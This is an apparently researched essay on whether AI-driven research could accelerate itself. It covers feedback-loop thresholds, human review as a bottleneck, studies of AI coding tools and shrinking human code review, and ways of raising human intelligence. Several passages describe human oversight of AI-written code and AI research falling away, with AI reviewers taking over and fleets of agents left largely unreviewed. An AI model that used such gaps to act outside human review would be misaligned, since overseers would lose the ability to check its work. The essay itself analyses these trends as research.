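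| Estimate | Type of software | Returns to research | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
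| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | from no change to 41% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The underlying measurements vary even more. One of Tadepalli's four inputs puts efficiency growth at only about 9% a year. This figure counts only improvements that work equally well on small and large computers, whereas most of the progress since 2012 came from methods that help much more at large scale. If a laboratory stopped adding computers, it might lose much of the growth that the other estimates include.

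The ratio also has to be higher if people still do some of the work. With returns of 1.07 and no upgrades to people, γ is positive only when the weight of machine work exceeds 0.93. With returns of 1.89, a weight of 0.53 is enough. Upgrading people could also make γ positive, but at returns of 1.07 and equal weights for people and machines, the people would have to do over 80% more research with each doubling of capability.

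Tadepalli's own model adds a further condition. As well as doing more work on the tasks they can already perform, machines have to take over new tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up progress. This condition looks easier to meet, with an estimated return of 3.45, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges come from sparse and mismatched data. The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together, and this may be the most useful finding.

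Even a precise estimate of returns would apply only to the present. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person to support the claim that greater intelligence brings at least proportionately greater design ability. According to Harris, Thorstad similarly objects that this comparison could show that the claim holds at one point on the scale, while the argument for an explosion needs it to hold all the way up. Ord reaches much the same conclusion mathematically. Measured returns above 1 are some evidence for acceleration, but they can't show whether it will last.

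### Drawing the loops

To check more complicated loops, Cunningham and colleagues draw a diagram with a point for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to any other that depends on it. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength. If a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

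They then add up all the ways the current level of technology affects the speed of further improvement. If the total exceeds 1, growth accelerates by itself, with outside inputs such as the number of researchers held fixed. If the total is exactly 1, growth is steady.

The growth equation fits this scheme. Existing technology affects further improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through machine work, with an elasticity of λs. Upgraded people add a third route, from technology through human ability to research, with an elasticity of λh(1−s). The three elasticities sum to 1 + γ. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the third route because they treat human labour as coming from outside the loop.

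Their diagrams also show how AI research could accelerate while the rest of technology does not. They separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with work in the wider economy. AI research can accelerate even if only narrow capability feeds back into it. An AI system might quickly get better at speeding up training code, because a computer can check the result within minutes, but hardly improve at choosing which protein a new drug should block. They think acceleration in narrow capability is more likely in the near term, but that it might spill over into broad capability, for instance if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

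Narrow progress could also stop early. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves, and progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other step. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

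Money can form another loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. In principle this could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. But it depends on building factories and data centres, and the calculation excludes it partly because it is expected to be slower.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1. The first number is the return to research, which they put at 1. One estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, and they assume that research effort, including staff and computing power, also triples.

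The second number is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points.

The remaining number is how much one more point raises research effort, which nobody has measured well. The paper therefore calculates how large it would have to be. To keep the loop going, 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, so a whole point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

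For comparison, the paper looks at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. That is roughly three-fifths of the required strength, so the paper concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

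They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. And making engineers faster raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Both points strengthen their conclusion.

This conclusion is weaker if, as the authors believe, each new point is now worth more than earlier ones were, which an average over the whole period would hide. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would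 push the threshold back up.

The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop is within about a factor of two of the threshold than that it is below the threshold. The paper describes the calculation as very rough and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Delay and human review

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a method that resembles the study of epidemics. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In the same way, a small improvement in AI builds on itself if it leads to a larger improvement in the next round of development. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number,

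R = χa/σ

where a is how much better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives the development process, and σ is how fast problems get harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from round to round.

In the growth equation's terms, R is λ[s + h(1−s)] divided by β, so it is above 1 exactly when γ is above zero. In the worked example, R is 0.83 when people stay as they are, 1.17 when they improve along with technology, and 1.5 when machines take over most of the work. Adding researchers or computers from outside speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model but leaves R unchanged, so fast progress is poor evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

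R can also fall again. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that problems get harder without bound as research approaches it. A loop can pass the threshold, speed up for some years and then drop back below it, until a new approach with a higher limit takes over. In one of Burtsev's scenarios R never reaches 1, but AI still reaches human level almost three years earlier than it would without feedback. In another, with feedback thirty times as strong, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less than six months instead of 72 years. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes and did not estimate them from data.

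Organisations can also pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements at the other add 0.4. Together they have an R of 1.1. Published papers and staff who change jobs could therefore start an acceleration that secrecy would prevent.

Burtsev accounts for delay, which the growth equation does not. An improvement takes time to produce better research, because somebody has to test it, build it into a new system and put that system to work. In Burtsev's basic model, this delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. A small gain can grow at most by a factor of R in each delay period, however many computers a laboratory adds. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, it could more than double in a year. With a delay of five years, as in a long drug trial, it could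 grow by only about 8% a year.

Human review affects both the delay and the fraction χ, which Burtsev calls "operational closure". People can stay in the loop without weakening it much if they check and use the machines' results efficiently. A fully automatic process can do worse if most of its results fail their tests or never reach the next system. But reviewers who can keep up with ten proposed improvements a week may not keep up with a thousand. Suppose R would be 1.5 if every useful result were used. If reviewers get through only 60% of those results, R falls to 0.9 and the gains die away.

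Upgraded humans might still have a role in reviewing results even when machines do nearly all the research. A reviewer who could check in an afternoon what now takes two weeks would shorten the delay and let more good results through. But she would need to get faster as the machines did, or unreviewed results would pile up again.

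## How much can one slow human step hold back the rest?

An overloaded reviewer can make a feedback loop die away. She also limits how fast any single project can finish. How much she slows a project depends on how much of the work stays at human speed and whether anything else can do that work.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same arithmetic applies to any job with a slow part. Suppose people account for a fraction p of the original working time. If they now work u times as fast, and everything else runs m times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

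1 / (p/u + (1−p)/m)

In a hypothetical 100-day project, people spend 10 days on decisions that only they can make. If machines do the other 90 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 days. The whole project then takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster than before, and the share of time spent on the decisions rises from a tenth to more than nine-tenths.

Making the machines another ten times faster saves less than a day. But if upgraded people decide twice as fast, the project takes 5.9 days, about 17 times faster than at the start.

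The overall speedup depends heavily on the share of work that stays slow. If human steps take 1% of the original time and machines do the rest 100 times faster, the whole project runs about 50 times faster. If human steps take half the original time, it runs only about twice as fast.

The argument also depends on people being the cause of the delay in the slow steps. A ten-year drug programme might involve four years of analysis and paperwork, one year of human decisions and five years of waiting to see how patients do. If machines do the analysis and paperwork 100 times faster and upgraded staff decide twice as fast, the programme still takes about five and a half years, and the staff upgrade accounts for only six months of the time saved. In software, where a test may take minutes, the same upgrade would remove a much larger share of the remaining time. Human-paced steps are therefore the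 main limit on progress in some fields but not in others.

### How easily can machines replace people?

Amdahl's law assigns people and machines to separate steps. In practice, extra machine work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. A laboratory with too few people who can judge which experiment is worth running might run fifty and look at the results. Economists often describe this with the formula

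output = [a·H^ρ + (1−a)·M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

H is human work, M is machine work, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on human work. ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), is the percentage by which an organisation that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of machine to human work if machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work. When ρ is 0.5, the elasticity is 2. When ρ is −1, it is 0.5. As ρ falls further, the elasticity approaches zero, and the two inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

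Let a be 0.5 and ρ be −1, and start with one unit of each kind of work. Output is then 1. With 10 units of machine work it rises to 1.82, and with 100 units to 1.98. It can never pass 2, because M^ρ is now 1/M, which shrinks towards zero as machine work grows and leaves an output of 2H. Unlimited machine work can therefore only double output. (With ρ at −1, the formula is Amdahl's law again, with a in place of p.)

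If people become twice as able, H is 2 and the ceiling rises to 4. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is a^(1/ρ) × H, so it rises in proportion to human ability.

This is the strongest reason to think upgraded humans would matter. In the example, people and machines start with equal influence on output. Once there are nine units of machine work, a 1% improvement in people raises output by 0.9%, while a 1% improvement in machines raises it by 0.1%. The growth equation discussed earlier kept these weights fixed, which implies an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is lower, the feedback strength γ falls as machines improve, unless people improve as well.

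A great deal then depends on ρ. The table keeps a at 0.5 and human work at one unit.

| Elasticity | ρ | Output with 100 units of machine work | Output with unlimited machine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | no limit |

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the American economy, so 0.5 is near the pessimistic end. At 0.87 output still has a ceiling, but it would have little practical effect, because machine work would have to grow more than a million-fold before output reached half of it. These estimates also cover machinery and equipment of every kind, and an AI that could do most of what a colleague does might replace people more easily than a lathe can.

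### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the effect on growth. Charles Jones also developed the 1995 model of research on which the growth equation is based.

They build on a 2019 paper that he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The paper treated AI as another stage in the history of automation. It found that bottlenecks might hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In 2025, Benjamin Jones applied the same reasoning to laboratories. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he argued that research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

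In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do any given task, but one task can't easily replace another. Even if every task except one could be done in unlimited amounts, the remaining task would still limit total output. Economies grow mainly because firms move tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

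They also calculate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950 but had kept buying better machines for the tasks already automated. About 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The calculation depends on knowing which tasks firms automated in each period. They got this information by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement", and they label the paper preliminary.

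If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the claim that work left to people holds back everything else. It also suggests that economies have usually solved this problem by automating tasks, and that improving people's abilities has helped little. Intelligence amplification would rely on improving those abilities, and there is little historical evidence of how well that works. A one-time upgrade would not be enough here either.

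Jones and Tonetti use their model to project two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both scenarios because automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. But in the second, incomes become infinite only when machines take over the last weak links.

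*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, though somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers do. The disagreement is partly about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects it sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Both figures are consistent with the model's equations.

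### What happens when code gets cheap

Software is a good place to look for weak links because little of the work has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits, then propose a set of changes in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main program. Somebody later packages the result as a release for users.

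*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared the two for about thirty weeks. It made this comparison for three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and submit a finished proposal. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and its last column gives the sum of the tools' separate effects.

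| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. The paper explains this gap with a version of the substitution formula in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. An elasticity of 0.25 fitted the autocomplete results best, which is well below the range usually estimated for capital and labour.

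With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code could raise the next stage's output by only about 59% and, after the later stages, releases by about 9%. Autocomplete had already raised releases by about that much, so in this model writing code faster could add almost nothing more. Interactive agents exceeded this limit, raising releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute gains above the limit to the agents' help with later stages, including commits and pull requests.

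The paper describes its model as highly stylised and fits it only to results from autocomplete. The first row of the table probably exaggerates the gain, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. Some developers may also have adopted the tools just as they were entering a busy period. In the same comparison for Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, commits rose by 23%, although Docker may itself make developers more productive. The count of releases, by contrast, may understate the gain, because it misses any growth in what each release contains, and thirty weeks may be too short for some of the new code to reach users.

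Users' adoption of new software may be another slow step. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users need time to discover good ones. If the second explanation is right, users' attention is the scarce input, and upgrading developers would not produce more of it.

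*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer view of the slow step at a mid-sized software firm. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff had unlimited use of AI coding tools.

The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero by the usual statistical standard. The researchers think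 these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still received a human approval with no comment.

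By these figures, the number of pull requests that received a human review with comments rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. People became only slightly faster at careful reading, and the company got more code through by requiring less of it per change.

Output could not have tripled if every change had still needed as much human attention as before. Reviewers seemed to limit output, but part of that limit was a company rule that managers could relax. It is less clear whether they were wise to do so. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code would be to maintain. They also consider the firm an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on tool spending.

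### Getting round the slow step

Critics of weak-link arguments say that organisations will redesign their work once machines make the delay expensive enough. If managers of the 100-day project find that half of the ten days of decisions were unnecessary, the project takes 5.9 days, the same as if upgraded people had made all the decisions twice as fast. If machines can make all the decisions at their usual speed, it takes one day. Either change is an alternative to upgrading people, and neither has to wait for a medical breakthrough.

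Organisations can also start the next step before the slow one ends. A drug company can build its factory while a trial is still running, and accept that it will waste the money if the drug fails. Cheap machine work makes this gamble more attractive. While a committee chooses between four designs, machines could develop all four and throw three away. This doesn't help when there are too many possible answers to prepare for, or when acting before the answer is known could hurt somebody. For example, a company can't treat patients widely before it knows the treatment is safe.

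Developers have begun to hand parts of the review step to AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39–46% of respondents used AI to draft review comments under human supervision, and 13–23% let it write comments on its own. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI reviewers because they had too many changes to read, as we would expect if the reply from reorganisation is right.

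*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same rate as before coding agents became available. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as running fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. This group already had less review than others in early 2024, when its rate was about 50%.

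Such changes are a problem for any model with a fixed elasticity. *GATE* (2025) models AI's effects on the economy using a single constant ρ, but acknowledges that the ease of replacing human work probably differs between tasks and changes over time. An elasticity of 0.25 was measured on an autocomplete tool from 2022, when machines could do little more than suggest the next lines of code. It may be a poor guide to a system that can also test the program and prepare its release.

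Some human work may be much harder to hand over to machines. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are promising, as a reason people might remain scarce in AI research even if machines do most of the other work. Compute for experiments could also be scarce, and upgrading people would not supply more of it.

If organisations are getting round their slow steps, the time from a first idea to a finished product should fall, but it rose at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones the same author wrote without it. By the end of the study, automatic approval had begun to shorten the wait for many changes.

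Gains at the end of the process should also catch up with gains at the beginning. Demirer and colleagues found mixed results. The percentage rise in pull requests was less than a third of the rise in commits with autocomplete, and about three-fifths with interactive agents. But the percentage rise in releases went from 28% of the rise in commits to 19%. The tools seem to have eased one constraint, leaving developers held up by the next. If a later generation of tools brought the rise in releases close to the rise in commits, that would be good evidence that the sequence of constraints was ending.

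Finally, removing a human step gives a lasting gain in speed only if the organisation doesn't have to restore it. Developers can approve unread code for months before a serious fault appears, and a company that has an expensive outage may bring its reviewers back. Researchers could find out which reviews were necessary by comparing several years of records of defects and repair costs from companies that had removed human review and from similar ones that had kept it.

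## Can human intelligence be raised enough, and soon enough?

When people are the slow step in a project, managers can remove that step, automate it, or find more capable people. The partnership argument depends on people continuing to become more capable. In the worked example, people's research output had to rise by at least 15% with every doubling of capability when people and machines carried equal weight. The most important methods are therefore those people can improve and repeat every few years.

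### Stimulant drugs

Drugs would be the quickest method, because a pill takes effect within hours. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, strengthen the brain's dopamine and noradrenaline signals. Modafinil keeps people awake, though researchers understand its action less well. Some healthy students and office workers take these drugs to try to think better.

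Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this on a task closer to real work than the usual memory and reaction tests. Participants saw a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination it could carry. As in planning a delivery route, the number of combinations grows so fast that trying them all is impractical. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart, taking each of the three drugs once and a placebo once. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they were getting.

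The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. But they didn't find the best combination any more often, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. They moved more items in and out, but each move added less value, apparently because they had begun to search at random.

The individual results were more worrying than the averages, because people whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, while the weaker performers improved. A laboratory that gave these drugs to its best problem-solvers might therefore lose more than it gained. But the participants took single doses and worked on four-minute puzzles, and persistence may help more when a tired researcher is checking data for the third week running.

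Other trials have found small benefits or none. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot study of men, methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, while modafinil had no significant effect. Participants in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* felt better on the drug but did no better on tests. Many of them already scored near the maximum on the attention test, so it could have missed an improvement. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some benefit to memory but none to attention or to planning and self-control. A slightly better memory is useful, but it is far less than an upgraded human would need, and a larger dose does not repeat the gain.

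### Brain–computer interfaces

An implanted interface records electrical activity in the brain, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough trial of daily use. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of a 45-year-old man's motor cortex. He was paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and few people could understand his speech. Over nearly two years, he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job.

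He averaged 56 words a minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest software got more than 99% of the words right. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, gives 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation. The fastest implant in the review reached 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that about a quarter of the words in that implant's output were wrong.

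This is a remarkable gain for a man who can barely speak. But the same brain surgery would give a healthy researcher a way to communicate that is only about a third as fast as her own voice. The cursor is even slower, at 2.9 bits a second, far below the 100 that Vinge hoped for in 1993.

Even a much faster version might not help her think. The electrodes pick up brain signals for moving the mouth, which come after a person has decided what to say. Current speech implants also send no signals back into the brain, so they can't supply a forgotten fact or the result of a calculation. None of these trials tested whether participants reasoned better. An implant that improved reasoning would have to do something these devices aren't designed to do, and its developers would then have to show that the benefit justified surgery on healthy people, so any date for its arrival is a guess.

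### Choosing embryos

Fertility clinics often produce several embryos for a couple and implant one. A company can read the DNA of each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical associations between thousands of genetic variants and people's results on intelligence tests. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without changing its DNA.

The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts intelligence and on how many embryos there are. With ten embryos, the best one should exceed a randomly chosen one by about

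15 × 1.54 × √(v/2) IQ points

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts through the genes a child inherits. The formula divides v by two because embryos from the same parents vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people. The highest of ten random draws is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

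Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos, which corresponds to a v of 0.5, far higher than any score could then achieve. The independent writer Gwern estimated in 2016 that a perfect score based on common variants could add 9 points, but that the best existing score would add only about 3. Karavani and colleagues also estimated about 3 points in 2019, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that such scores could never add more than about 6 points, based on a study of siblings that gives a v of 0.14.

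In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics advertised a higher figure, 14 points, but this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that.

| Estimate | Score assumed | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Much better than those available | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, 2016 | Best possible from common variants | 9 points |
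| Gwern, 2016 | Best then available | about 3 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | Those then available | about 3 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | Best possible, judged from siblings | about 6 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | The company's own | about 7 points |

Nucleus's result exceeds the 6-point maximum, but the two calculations measure different things. The company's v of 0.19 includes a correction for the unreliability of its test, which consisted of a few minutes of verbal and numerical questions. If about 60% of the variation in scores on that test reflects lasting differences between people, the uncorrected figure is around 0.11, which is within the critic's limit. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than scores on one short test, but the last few points of the claimed gain depend on it. Nobody has compared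 the adult abilities of children selected this way with those of their unselected siblings.

Actual patients would usually gain less than any figure in the table. Many couples don't get ten healthy embryos, and the chosen one may fail to implant. When Gwern allowed for such losses in two groups of IVF patients, the expected gain using the scores available at the time fell to 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Parents can already buy polygenic embryo screening. One woman told CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, mainly hoping for a healthy baby. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that in 2025 a competitor, Herasight, offered a predictor worth 6 to 9 IQ points. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised clinics not to use polygenic screening yet. The advertising industry's watchdog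 recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, confirms that the method is not part of standard care.

A gain of 7 points would still matter for research if enough parents used the method. Discoveries may depend heavily on a small number of exceptionally able people, and a modest rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of such people. If a whole generation gained 7 points and the spread of IQs stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. But if parents used the method for 1% of births, the number would rise by only about 3%.

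The larger difficulty is how long children take to grow up and train. A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047 and might finish a doctorate several years later. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, and larger effects to accumulate over generations.

Iterated embryo selection could fit several generations of selection into less time than one child needs to grow up. In a laboratory, scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make a new set of embryos, and repeat the process. In theory, several rounds could raise intelligence by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from such cells. Success would make the eventual gain much larger, but the child born from the last embryo would still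 need to grow up.

### Editing genes

Editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among the variants its parents passed on. Because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, scientists would need to alter a great many at once to produce a large gain, and any of these changes might have other effects. In an example from *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), mice with extra copies of one receptor gene learned faster but also seemed to feel more pain.

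Pearce is enthusiastic about biological enhancement, but even he expects inherited improvements to accumulate over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He has more hope for adults editing the genes in their own cells, which would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. He accepts that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them, but he expects people to experiment on themselves, with software to help them plan the changes.

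Repeated self-improvement requires a way to tell real gains from chance variation, and self-experimenters would struggle to do this. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the same person's IQ results differ by 8 points on average between tests taken a month apart. Someone who edited a few genes and then scored 5 points higher would have learned almost nothing about whether the edits worked, and the next person to try it would have the same problem without a comparison group.

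### Brain emulation

An emulation would be a working software copy of a particular brain. Its owner could run it faster on faster computers, copy it, or test a change on one copy while keeping another unchanged. Of all forms of human enhancement, emulation would be the least limited by the pace of biology.

Researchers would first need a map of the brain's neurons and connections. Connectomics, the field that makes such maps, has advanced quickly. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains roughly half a billion connections.

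The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. Better microscopes and AI that traces neurons automatically could help map a brain that large. But a map of connections leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes as the animal learns. Modellers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't derive all of the worm's behaviour from it. Reproducing a person's memories and skills would require far more detail, so nobody can give a sensible date for the first human emulation.

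### AI tools as amplification

Vinge's standard for amplified intelligence includes close partnership with a computer, and by that standard AI tools have already amplified more people than all the methods above. A researcher needs no surgery and can use a better model the day it comes out. Much of the added ability belongs to the tool, though, and she still needs her own skill to notice its mistakes.

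Controlled trials have found that people can gain or lose skill when they use AI, depending largely on whether it does the thinking for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some of nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey used GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away answers. They did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

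The second version prevented the loss without producing a lasting gain, but other tutors have done better. Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class built around active discussion, and in less time. Each student tried both methods on different topics, so differences in ability between students are unlikely to explain the result.

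People who use AI at work may learn less than students in a course with a good tutor. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, from 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Some participants asked the assistant to explain things and learned more than those who let it write all the code.

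Experienced people may also lose skill when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that after doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI for some examinations, their detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without it fell from 28% to 22%. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. The result is still a warning, because these doctors had done thousands of examinations before they began using AI.

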